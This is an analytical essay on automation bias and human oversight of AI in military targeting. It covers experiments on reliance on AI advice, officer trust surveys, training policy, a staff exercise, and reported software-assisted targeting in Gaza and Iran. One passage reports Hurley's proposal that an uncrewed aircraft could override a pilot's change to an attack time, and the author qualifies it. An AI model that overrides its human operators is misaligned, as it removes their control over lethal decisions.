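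The display determines what the operator can check. An icon or a ranking shows a conclusion without the evidence, so an officer who wants to question the conclusion has to look elsewhere. A screen that highlights only suspected targets may also draw attention away from everything unmarked, which makes errors of omission more likely.

Algorithm aversion has other causes. People trust a system less after they see it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. People who think they are good at a task may also reject a machine's advice unfairly. Fear of blame could also contribute. People tend to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, so an officer may feel safer rejecting a strike on a real launcher than approving one on a bus that the system has mistaken for a launcher.

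The same officer can therefore make both errors. He may stop checking the program's recommendations after months of good ones, then start ignoring them after one notorious mistake, even where the program outperforms him.

### An experiment in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on features such as wing and tail shape.

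Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. The advice was wrong about half the time.

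Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. With other factors held constant, people at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. For familiarity alone, the chance rose more sharply, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

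Self-confidence also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. People switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds.

The curve doesn't quite measure automation bias, because Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing has no strong reason to resist advice. The high end of the knowledge scale includes few participants, because only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

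Among people who had done poorly in practice, those with little AI background used the advice accurately only about half the time, no better than chance, while those with more background did so nearly 70% of the time. So knowledge of AI seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad, as well as affecting how often they took it. But the experiment compared people who already differed in what they knew, so it doesn't show that giving a novice a one-hour briefing on AI would increase over-reliance.

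### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice much less often than the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for civilians. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. The rate when the AI is wrong is more useful to a headquarters. For those trials, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed the bad advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, with 95% confidence intervals that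 don't overlap (4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%).

They suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the gap, which is plausible but far from established. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. More of the cadets were male (72% against 43%), and they got more of the practice rounds right (77% against 52%). The adjustment covers some of these differences, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, for which they earned a small course bonus. AI background, which is part of the suggested explanation, did not predict errors once the model accounted for whether someone was a cadet.

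The results on algorithm aversion are harder to accept at face value. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias in both groups. They say they looked only at trials where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals suggest otherwise:

expected civilian trials with AI advice: 702 people × 5 easy rounds × 4/9 ≈ 1,560
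civilian trials in the reported results: 1,592

The reported total indicates that the trials in which the AI and the participant agreed were not removed. If those trials are included, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received correct advice and kept the answer counts as "averse". That would also explain why the rates are so high. The AI was right in about half the trials, or roughly 800 for the civilians, and the researchers recorded 718 rejections, a rate of about 90% that would be extraordinary if all of it were distrust. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer. This problem doesn't affect the finding on automation bias, because switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice is an error however one counts the other trials.

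### What officers say they trust

For *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko, a professor at the US Army War College, surveyed a more senior group, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer received one of five descriptions of a military AI system. Four combined a level of decision, tactical or strategic, with a type of oversight, human or machine. The fifth specified neither and served as a baseline. The officers rated their trust in the system and their support for it from one to five.

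The officers' trust fell most, by 18.8% compared with the baseline, for AI that makes strategic decisions under machine oversight, and by 10.5% for strategic AI under human oversight. But they gave the most support to tactical AI under machine oversight, significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests they may feel obliged to accept such weapons because their services expect speed to decide the next war. If he is right, an officer's support for a system is poor evidence that the officer believes it works.

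*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a separate experiment on what would raise trust in AI among officers at the same colleges. Each officer rated nine imaginary systems with randomly chosen features. On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. The officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control. Risk to civilians had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 when that risk was highest. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

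Lushenko argues that these results contradict scholars who say soldiers defer uncritically to machines. The results do show that officers have demanding standards when given a system's precision and the number of civilians it will kill. An officer looking at a ranked list has neither figure and must notice when a particular recommendation is wrong. Stated trust may be a poor predictor of that ability. The West Point cadets and the matched civilians had almost the same average trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often.

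### From an online survey to a headquarters

Estimates of automation bias differed by a factor of two between civilians and cadets, so the civilian percentages can't be applied directly to trained staff. Cadets are a better guide, but they are students with no command experience. Kahn and colleagues want similar tests of sergeants, mid-career officers and other services.

Some differences suggest that working officers would do better than either group. They know their equipment, can ask for another image, and have colleagues who may object. Other differences suggest they would do worse. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for the complacency that can develop over months of good advice. Its participants weren't tired or frightened, and no general was waiting for an answer. The AI was also wrong about half the time, whereas a system in service might be wrong in one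 case in twenty or one in a hundred, and that kind of record seems to encourage over-reliance.

The task may matter even more than the type of person doing it. In the easy rounds, a careful participant could compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide and see that the AI was wrong. An officer often has no such guide for checking a ranking based on radar tracks, radio signals and old reports. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, so it does not show how often people miss a danger because the machine gave no alert.

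The West Point result is encouraging for tasks where trained people can check the answer themselves. It is weak evidence about an officer approving the fortieth target on a list at the end of a night shift. The Patriot cases are probably a better warning for that situation, even though they involved older software.

### Remedies for bad reliance

Designers have proposed several ways to help people use machine advice better. These methods can make people more confident, or make them follow advice more often, without improving their decisions.

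**Showing uncertainty.** The aircraft experiments tested a simple version of this by describing the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the matched civilians barely distinguished between the two. The researchers had randomised which advice was right, so both advisers were wrong equally often. The label therefore increased reliance but could not have improved accuracy. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, but that would be true only if the label had been informative. A label on a real screen would help only if testers had shown that high-confidence recommendations are right more often.

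Labels may also fail to influence the people who need them. In the nine-country study, the description of testing made little difference to people whose general trust in AI was below the median. Horowitz and Kahn infer that people consider a system's past performance only once they are willing to trust the technology at all.

If officers must record their own judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation, the recommendation can't shape their first look at the evidence. Both aircraft experiments used this method, and participants were also reminded of their first answer. Civilians still followed wrong advice in about 18% of the relevant trials, so the method doesn't eliminate automation bias. It may well have reduced the bias, but the experiments can't show this because neither included a group that saw the advice first. The recorded judgments also let supervisors see how often officers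 change their minds and whether the changes are improvements. However, recording a judgment takes time and does little good if the officer is guessing.

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, as Kahn and colleagues summarise it, found that the most effective designs get people to question the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI, so there is reason to be wary of a language model that adds a fluent paragraph to each target. An explanation such as "this vehicle has a launch rail at the rear", with the relevant part of the image enlarged, at least gives the officer something to check, whereas "multiple indicators support this assessment" mainly makes the recommendation sound better.

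**Second reviewers.** None of these experiments tested whether a second officer catches what the first one misses. If two people each followed bad advice 8.3% of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would follow it in only 0.7% of cases. But their errors are likely to be related, because both see the same screen and the second may know that the first has approved. Several people in the Patriot crew saw the same misleading symbol. They needed a reviewer with different information, such as a headquarters that knew a Tornado was on its way home. Lushenko also cites research in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, so a person and a machine together are not reliably better than either alone.

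**Planted errors.** Instructors can insert known mistakes into a system's recommendations and see who notices. This has some indirect support, since people make fewer automation-bias errors with aids whose accuracy varies. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", according to Hawley, but a recommendation doesn't show that such training works. Instructors should plant errors only in exercises, because a false target on a live list could lead to a real strike if the officer misses it.

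## Educating commanders, staffs and operators

The Patriot crews of 2003 had plenty of training, but it taught them to trust the screen and fire early. More hours of the same drills would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown. The content of a course on military AI therefore matters more than its length, and it has to suit the job. Senior leaders approve systems they may never use, commanders and their staffs plan with them, and operators work the controls or read the screen.

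### What each group has to know

A senior leader judges a system mostly from test reports. Before approving the program that ranks 40 targets, she needs to understand why a detector that is 95% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. She should refuse approval if the tests don't resemble the planned use. She should also decide beforehand what would make her withdraw approval, such as a strike on a civilian vehicle, because that is much harder to settle once a headquarters depends on the program.

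Commanders and staffs choose where a system works, against which targets, and how much time people get to check it, so they need to know the conditions attached to its legal review and ethics assessment. They should stop using the ranking program if its data are too old or if the pace leaves no time for the checks on which its approval depended. They must also remember how to build a target list by hand, because otherwise they can't easily work without the program or reject a bad list.

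Operators need to know what evidence the output is based on, which mistakes the system commonly makes, and how to stop it. An officer can stop using the ranking program and go back to the images at any time, but the tank hunter can't be recalled after launch. Its operators should therefore practise cancelling a launch, for example when a line of buses enters the search area. Stopping a system isn't always the safe choice, though. A Patriot crew that switches off the automatic mode during a real attack may let a missile through, so its exercises have to mix simulated attacks with false alarms.

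### Training duties in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense gives the main training duties for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. They must certify that operators have trained in a weapon's capabilities, doctrine and procedures, so that they can exercise appropriate judgment and use the weapon carefully and lawfully. They must also set up training and review it periodically to ensure that operators and commanders understand how the weapon's autonomy works and its limits in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes.

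The Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness sets policy for training individuals, units and staffs. Combatant commanders must use each weapon in keeping with its testing, its approval and its operators' training. If a unit has trained with the tank hunter only over desert, its commander has a reason besides the legal conditions not to use it over the valley.

The directive requires certification only for operators. Commanders must understand the weapon's limits, but no one has to certify that they do. The directive doesn't require any training for the senior officials who approve a weapon, although they must verify that everyone else's training is adequate. Services certify that operators "have been trained", which an attendance list could satisfy. The directive doesn't specify training hours, a test or an interval between reviews.

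Training operators "periodically" is also a poor fit for software that engineers can retrain overnight. In the invented example, the tank hunter began to mistake farm trailers for tanks after its update for tanks covered in tyres. An operator certified the week before would have learned an outdated list of its weaknesses. It would be better to require a short new lesson whenever testers find that a model's typical mistakes have changed.

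These duties cover the ranking program only if it is part of a weapon system, so an officer may need a certificate to launch a munition but not to approve forty targets.

### The 2020 strategy and the 2026 curriculum

Congress required a broader plan, and the Department of Defense (2020) called for targeted training across its entire workforce in its AI Education Strategy. The strategy groups people by whether they lead, drive, create, embed, facilitate or employ AI. For example, senior officials lead AI, while end users employ it.

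A related model came from the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon, working with a national commission on AI and the Pentagon's AI office of the time. It has seven types of worker:

- AI experts, who lead design and oversee testing.
- Developers, who select data and train models.
- Deployment specialists, who install and maintain systems.
- End users.
- Tactical leaders without a technical background, who say what a unit needs and lead its operations.
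- Strategic leaders without a technical background, who set objectives and oversee wider use.
- Support staff, such as lawyers and contracting officers.

Sorting people this way avoids sending generals and programmers on the same course. But for leaders, the model mostly lists questions, such as how much they need to know and when they should learn it. For end users, it specifies only "normal systems training", which the Patriot crews had. It also has no separate type for planning staff, who decide how many minutes an officer gets for each target.

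In June 2026 a White House memorandum gave the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary 120 days, until 3 October, to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum". The curriculum must teach relevant personnel to use AI systems in line with official guidance and keep them informed about what the newest AI can and cannot do. Existing federal courses on AI and cybersecurity are supposed to fit with it.

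As of early December, no such curriculum appears to be public. The departments may have missed the deadline or may be teaching from an unpublished version, since the order doesn't require publication. It also doesn't specify who counts as relevant, how many hours of training they need or whether they have to pass a test. The curriculum has to teach the official guidance, but the new Directive 3000.09 and the new policy on governing AI, both ordered by the same memorandum, were due only a month before the curriculum. If those were late, the course writers had no final rules to teach.

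Congress has dealt with smaller parts of the problem. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 gives the Pentagon a year from 18 December 2025 to add AI to its cybersecurity training, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025). The training could help staff realise that an enemy may have tampered with the data behind a target list. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* describes a House proposal for the following year's act that would require civilians who buy equipment to stay proficient in AI. Their education matters because they write the contracts that determine whether the military can see a supplier's test data.

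### Courses in the armed services

AI tools have spread faster than training in how to use them. On 9 December 2025 the War Department (2025) launched GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial language models, saying it would help create an "AI-first" workforce. By February 2026 it had more than a million users, according to *Every Marine AI Warrior* (2026), a blog post about a Marine Corps message on AI literacy.

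The Air Force wants everyone to have basic AI literacy. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce* says that people who hold or want AI-related jobs will have to prove their skill, whereas finishing a course used to be enough. Requiring proof of skill is the right kind of check, but the officer who approves targets may not hold an AI-related job, so the plan might set a lower standard for that officer than for the programmer who maintains the software the officer uses.

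Some officers study the subject in much more depth. The Naval War College offers a graduate certificate in ethics and emerging military technology, for which students write a research paper. The Air Force Fellows programme sends experienced officers away from their units for a year. One fellow, an F-15 pilot, spent the year at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and wrote a study of uncrewed aircraft. These programmes reach few people, and although writing a paper shows that an officer can reason about autonomy, it doesn't test whether he would notice an old photograph at the end of a night shift.

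Younger officers will get more teaching. Soldier Systems Daily (2026) reported that in October 2026 the US Naval Academy announced a school for information warfare, robotics, autonomous systems and "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Its graduates will not run a headquarters for years.

Older courses may also be preparing staffs for a pace of work that no longer exists. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a conference in 2026 that the Army's artillery school at Fort Sill teaches that a corps-level fire support cell can handle 13 or 14 targets a day. AFCEA (2026), an association for military communications and intelligence, quotes him as saying that US forces handled more than 1,000 a day in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, but the total he then gave, 13,000 in 38 days, averages about 340 a day. He was also comparing one cell with a whole campaign,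 so the gap is smaller than it sounds.

It is probably still large. In a 12-hour shift, a cell with 14 targets has about 50 minutes for each. If AI tools raised its load to 100, it would have about seven. Stanley attributed the success to rethinking methods with digital tools instead of following doctrine. If he is right, schools have to teach both the new methods and which old checks a staff must keep when it has seven minutes per target.

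### Hurley's advice for air planners

Major James Hurley, an F-15 pilot, wrote *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (2026) for officers who will plan missions in which armed, uncrewed aircraft fly alongside crewed fighters. Planners turn a commander's aims into rules of engagement and special instructions. This works with human pilots because they understand tasks that nobody spelled out and adjust when the plan stops making sense. Hurley argues that an AI-enabled aircraft can't do this reliably, so planners have to give it more explicit instructions and leave fewer decisions to it.

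He suggests dividing authority by how far an action's effects reach. Planners should control choices that affect the wider operation, such as changing the time of an attack, accepting a higher risk of losses or breaking radio silence, while pilots should control choices that affect only their own fight. For example, planners might let the uncrewed aircraft supply sensor data to help identify another aircraft, but allow only a human to declare that other aircraft hostile and give permission to fire.

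To write such instructions, planners must learn how well the operators understand the system, what it can sense and do, and what the mission will be like. In a ground attack, planners must consider civilian harm, weather and weak satellite navigation signals, while in air combat the positions of friendly and enemy aircraft matter more. Hurley also wants the system to report how certain its results are, where its sensor was and when the data was collected, so that operators can decide whether to look again.

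Hurley's most practical argument is that pilots need to train with these aircraft in live flight as well as in simulators, because live flying involves weather, friction and unexpected behaviour that a simulator can't fully reproduce. If an aircraft loses track of its target, for instance, the pilot may have to confirm that it has found the same target again before it continues, and pilots need to practise this until it becomes a habit. Air Force officials cited in a 2024 report to Congress, however, expected crews to train virtually, so that the aircraft would fly less and cost less to maintain.

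Hurley offers no experiment comparing live and simulated training, but the argument has merit because a simulator contains only the problems that someone programmed into it. Crews need simulators as well as live flying, because an instructor can repeatedly simulate a dangerous failure that may occur only once in a thousand live flights.

One of his proposals would let the aircraft override a pilot who tries to change the time of an attack, if planners have reserved control over it. That protects the plan, but the pilot may want a delay because a bus has just driven up to the target. The aircraft should never refuse an order to call off the attack, and pilots would have to learn exactly which other commands it will refuse.

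### Ethics teaching matched to the job

The January 2026 AI strategy gives ethics teachers little encouragement. Its treatment of ethics led to the Defense One headline *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Military writers have continued to argue that teaching ethics is useful.

The national commission on AI concluded in 2021 that forces could use autonomous weapons lawfully if a person authorised their use and engineers had designed and tested them properly. Lieutenant Colonel Ross Coffey noted that its 747-page report said little about what either condition meant. To address this, *Ethics* (Coffey, 2021), his paper for the Naval War College certificate, sets out what each of seven types of worker should learn.

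Coffey argues that tactical leaders should practise deciding when to trust a system and should tell testers how an enemy might adapt. He thinks strategic leaders should learn to judge where data came from, who is liable if a system performs badly, and whether a weapon could escalate a conflict. He gives the example of a government that is willing to kill for some interest but not to have its own people die for it. Uncrewed weapons make it easier to fight for such an interest, but the enemy may be defending something it is willing to die for and may respond accordingly.

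The case for matching education to role is strong, because a lesson on escalation would not help an operator who has to tell a launcher from a crane. Coffey's weakest recommendation is for end users. He wants them to have a basic understanding of ethics and AI and to recognise that they remain accountable. An officer with 40 targets would learn that he will answer for mistakes, but not how to find them. He needs less theory than a general and far more practice at finding mistakes.

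Staff colleges can teach this using existing ethics. In his paper for a 2026 symposium at the Army's staff college, Bain argues that "appropriate" human judgment needs a foundation, which he finds in the just war tradition and in familiar theories about outcomes, duties and character. An instructor could ask what the strike would achieve and whom it would harm, what checks the force owes the villagers, and whether a conscientious officer would approve it without reviewing it. These questions make for a good discussion only if someone has noticed that the vehicle may be gone.

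### Triage, supplies and a "59 percent" label

The philosopher Shannon French, who holds a chair with the foundation that supports the Army's staff college, thinks people pay too little attention to data-driven decisions that don't involve autonomous weapons. In *War and Technology*, French examines software that advises medics, moves supplies or identifies possible enemies.

Medics in combat sometimes have to choose whom to treat first. French doubts that having a program choose for them would lessen their guilt, because a medic could still wonder whether she should have overruled it. French also warns against comparing only the number of errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that medics misjudge 100 of 1,000 casualties, including 15 of the 150 women, while a program misjudges 80, including 60 of the women. The program makes fewer errors overall but raises the error rate for women from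 10% to 40%. A senior leader who had learned to ask only about overall accuracy would approve it.

Software for supplies and routes, which seems less dangerous, can predict which units are about to run short of parts and send the parts in time. A wrong stock record or a cyberattack can still leave a unit with nothing, so French wants backups and manual overrides. Staffs would have to rehearse with them, since a backup that nobody has used for two years may not work when they need it.

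Her most interesting argument is about teaching statistics. She takes up a scenario by Daniel Eichler and Ronald Thompson in which a soldier's device warns of three men a kilometre away and rates them 59% likely to be hostile. It offers to investigate further, pass the track to a drone or arrange a strike. If such scores are accurate, about 41 of every 100 groups with this score are not hostile. Eichler and Thompson worry that soldiers will read 59% as "hostile", and want to teach them how statistics and algorithms work.

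French replies that giving a soldier information is different from giving him a label. A soldier who sees where the men are and what they are doing has to decide for himself whether they are hostile, while one who sees the label "hostile", even with a percentage, starts from the machine's conclusion. She is probably right about what the screen should show, but that isn't a reason to leave statistics out of the training. An officer with 40 targets needs some order in which to look at them, and every order implies a judgment. Designers can show the evidence before the score, and instructors can teach officers what the score means.

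French also tells of a US Marine colonel, Michael Campbell, who had orders to destroy three tanks outside a poor settlement in Somalia in 1992. As his unit approached, the turrets turned towards it, and his men urgently asked to fire. Something made him refuse, and then the hatches opened and children climbed out. The crews had abandoned the tanks, and the children were playing in them. French asks how much more pressure Campbell would have felt to fire if an AI system had firmly identified the tanks as targets.

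The story ended well, but his hesitation might have killed marines if enemy crews had been inside. Instructors can't reliably teach that kind of instinct, but they can teach officers to turn a vague doubt into a question that somebody can answer quickly.

### An exercise with one old target

The following exercise, with invented details, shows how. At 06:00 a staff receives a ranked list of 40 suspected launchers in the farming valley. The instructor has loaded the list on a training copy of the program, not connected to any unit that can fire. Four officers take ten targets each and have ten minutes for each one.

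Number 14 is a launcher beside a farm, with a score of 94% and the note "updated 05:40". The vehicle was there when the satellite photographed it, but that was at 04:10 the previous morning, almost 26 hours before the staff received the list. 05:40 is only when the program last recalculated its ranking. The program gives no warning because it flags only data more than two days old. A drone report from 22:15, in a different folder, shows an empty track and a bus next to the farmhouse.

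To find the error, the officer has to open the original image and compare its timestamp with the time on the list. The object does look like a launcher, so checking its appearance won't help.

She should ask the intelligence cell when anyone last saw the vehicle and whether a newer report covers the farm, because those questions lead to the drone report. If she only asks whether the target is valid, a colleague may look at the same screen and say yes.

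**Deciding.** She tells the chief of staff, who takes the target off the strike list for now and requests another drone flight. He also has to consider the other 39 targets, since the misleading time may appear on all of them. If the staff can't find out when the satellite took the other images, the commander should refuse the whole list until they can.

The officer then writes down what happened:

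| Item | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| Target | Number 14, suspected launcher beside a farm |
| Shown on the list | 94%, "updated 05:40" |
| Evidence found | Image from 04:10 yesterday. Drone report from 22:15 shows no launcher and a bus by the house. |
| Decision | Chief of staff puts the target on hold at 06:52 and requests a drone flight for 07:30. |
| Further action | Check the image times of all other targets. Tell the supplier that the "updated" note is misleading. |

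A log that said only "rejected, poor data" would not let anyone check the decision or fix the screen.

The instructor should also include a real launcher that looks doubtful, perhaps one half hidden by a tarpaulin and given a score of 61%, and a fresh drone image that confirms it is a launcher. Otherwise a staff could pass by rejecting everything unusual. The instructor can make later runs harder by cutting the time to two minutes per target, starting at the end of a night shift or having someone play an impatient general.

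One planted target says little about a staff's ability. A staff that catches half of such errors will pass half the time. Suppose the instructor instead spreads five old targets over five lists and requires the staff to catch at least four. If each catch is independent of the others:

staff that catches 75% of errors: 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 63% chance of passing
staff that catches 50% of errors: 5 × 0.5⁴ × 0.5 + 0.5⁵ ≈ 19% chance of passing

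Five errors in 200 targets are also rare enough that officers won't expect one on every page.

### Whether training changes decisions

The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the civilians did, but the two groups differed in more than their education. Other studies give reason to doubt that general knowledge is enough. French describes an experiment in which graduate students judged the image model that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. All the students had taken at least one course in machine learning, yet too many of them trusted the model until the researchers explained what it was responding to.

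Professional experience doesn't reliably protect people from automation bias. French quotes a review by the MIT researcher M.L. Cummings, which describes a study of commercial pilots using a flight-planning tool. When the situation was uncertain, 40% of them thought less about the problem, or not at all, and accepted the computer's faulty plan, although they had tools to examine it. In a similar military study, pilots tended to accept routes they could always have improved considerably. French also mentions a medical study in which senior doctors were much more likely than junior ones to trust their own judgment over an AI system's advice. This could mean that experience reduces automation bias, or that senior doctors also reject good advice.

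None of these studies tested a course's effect by giving it to one group and withholding it from a similar one. A staff college could do this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning officers to take the training now or next term, then giving each a list with one planted error. If training raised the share who found the error from 50% to 75%, about 58 officers in each group would give the college an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The college should repeat the test some months later to see whether the improvement lasts.

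### Training and blame

The most serious objection to this training is that it makes users responsible for the faults of badly designed systems. A training certificate could make the officer more of a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a system fails. If he fails to notice the problem with target 14, an investigator can point out that he passed the course, and perhaps nobody will ask why the screen showed a misleading time.

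Hurley largely shares this concern, even though he wants more training. He compares the operator of a poorly designed system to a baseball batter who starts with two strikes and can't make another mistake. He says the people who fight should not bear this burden, and he wants experienced operators to work with engineers during development, when changes are still possible. French's example of the Boeing 737 Max crashes shows how little a user can sometimes do, since the pilots couldn't regain manual control when the automation failed.

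Users would be no better off without training. They would still sign off on the targets, and would be less able to recognise a bad system or explain what was wrong with it. But training helps only if it gives them some power over the system. Staffs must be free to stop using it without harming their careers, and the results of exercises must reach the people who can change it. If one officer in twenty fails to notice that a target image is out of date, she may need more practice. If most of a well-trained class fails to notice, the supplier should show the time of the image on the screen, and the senior leader who approved the program should suspend it until the supplier does so.

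## Human approval of targets in Gaza and Iran

Nobody was harmed when participants in the aircraft experiments followed bad advice, but officers in Israel's war in Gaza and the American war with Iran have approved real targets that software helped to produce, sometimes hundreds in a day. Both militaries insist that people made the decisions. Much of the evidence about how carefully those people decided comes from anonymous officers and officials, and neither government has released enough information to confirm or refute it.

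### Lavender and the Gospel

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program, Lavender, that searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents for features shared with known militants. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they belonged to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, the program marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

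A separate program, the Gospel, recommends buildings as targets. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* repeats an earlier +972 report that the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically". The article also describes a third tool, Where's Daddy?, which tracked people marked by Lavender and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families.

According to the officers, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that they spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was a man.

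That check could catch only the mistake of listing a woman, since the groups' military wings have no women. It would miss a man listed by mistake because he shared a militant's name or now used a militant's old phone.

The officers' figures allow a rough calculation, if the sample was representative and every marked person got a review:

people wrongly marked: 37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700
reviews of 20 seconds: 37,000 × 20 / 3,600 ≈ 206 hours
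reviews of 10 minutes: 37,000 × 10 / 60 ≈ 6,170 hours

A hundred officers working 12-hour shifts could have spent ten minutes on every name and finished in a little over five days. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, so fewer names needed review. If the officers' account is right, the 20-second reviews resulted more from a choice about staffing and pace than from the number of suspects.

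Two of the officers also said that the army allowed attacks expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. They said it accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander on several occasions. A fixed allowance makes it easy to skip the judgment that proportionality requires for each attack. It also ignores errors in identifying targets. If one marked man in ten was not a militant, attacks on those men had no military advantage to weigh against the deaths, all of which were civilian.

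### The Israeli denials

The Israeli military rejected the central claim on the day the story appeared. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own restrictions. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, in a passage quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). In its full reply, published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military added that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each target.

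These statements contradict the officers' accounts less than they seem to. A database that combines sources can also produce a score, and whether that score "identifies" a militant depends partly on how the word is defined. The military was also describing its rules, while the officers were describing what they said people did, and tired officers can stop making the independent checks that a directive requires.

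Israel's use of software to help produce targets is well established, and Opinio Juris notes that the military does not appear to deny producing large numbers of targets this way. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says the organisation has separately documented automated tools in Gaza, some of which use AI. However, the 37,000 names, the 10% error rate, the 20 seconds and the civilian allowances all come from Abraham's anonymous sources. The Guardian published a similar account, but according to Fortune (2024), +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper, so the Guardian's story does not independently confirm them.

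The detailed accounts of six officers are still substantial evidence, and the officers had little obvious reason to incriminate themselves. But they could have generalised from their own units or from the most chaotic weeks. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the evidence suggests the tools served speed more than accuracy, but says nobody can fully verify the claims unless Israel opens its systems to inspection.

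### A thousand targets in 24 hours

American commanders have been more willing to talk about volume. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report by Lyngaas from spring 2026, quotes retired General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command before Admiral Cooper. Kurilla said the command had built a system that could "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", with capacity for more, and that Cooper was using it against Iran. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day, 28 February, but the average over 38 days was about 340 a day.

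In March, Cooper said that AI helped his staff sort through large amounts of data but that people always made the final decision to strike. Chomsky reports in *U.S. military commander reveals how artificial intelligence is used to accelerate targeting* that US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by then. Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "AI is not making lethal decisions."

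The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how the Maven Smart System, a shared targeting map, combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture. The system then identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated plans for the direction of attack and the munitions.

Reports conflict on what the language model inside Maven does. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The two accounts may differ partly in wording, because a point of interest becomes a target once staff validate it. Hegseth's statement is compatible with either account because it covers who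 gives final approval but not how much that person examines.

### What 86 seconds means

One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. No headquarters works like that, and other arrangements would give very different figures. The staffing below is hypothetical.

| Arrangement for 1,000 targets | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| One person approves all of them in 24 hours | 86 seconds |
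| Ten reviewers are on duty day and night, with one for each target | 14 minutes |
| The same ten reviewers work, but two must check each target | 7 minutes from each reviewer |
| One person spends 15 seconds on each of 800 targets that others checked before the war, and the remaining time on 200 new ones | 15 seconds or about 6 minutes |
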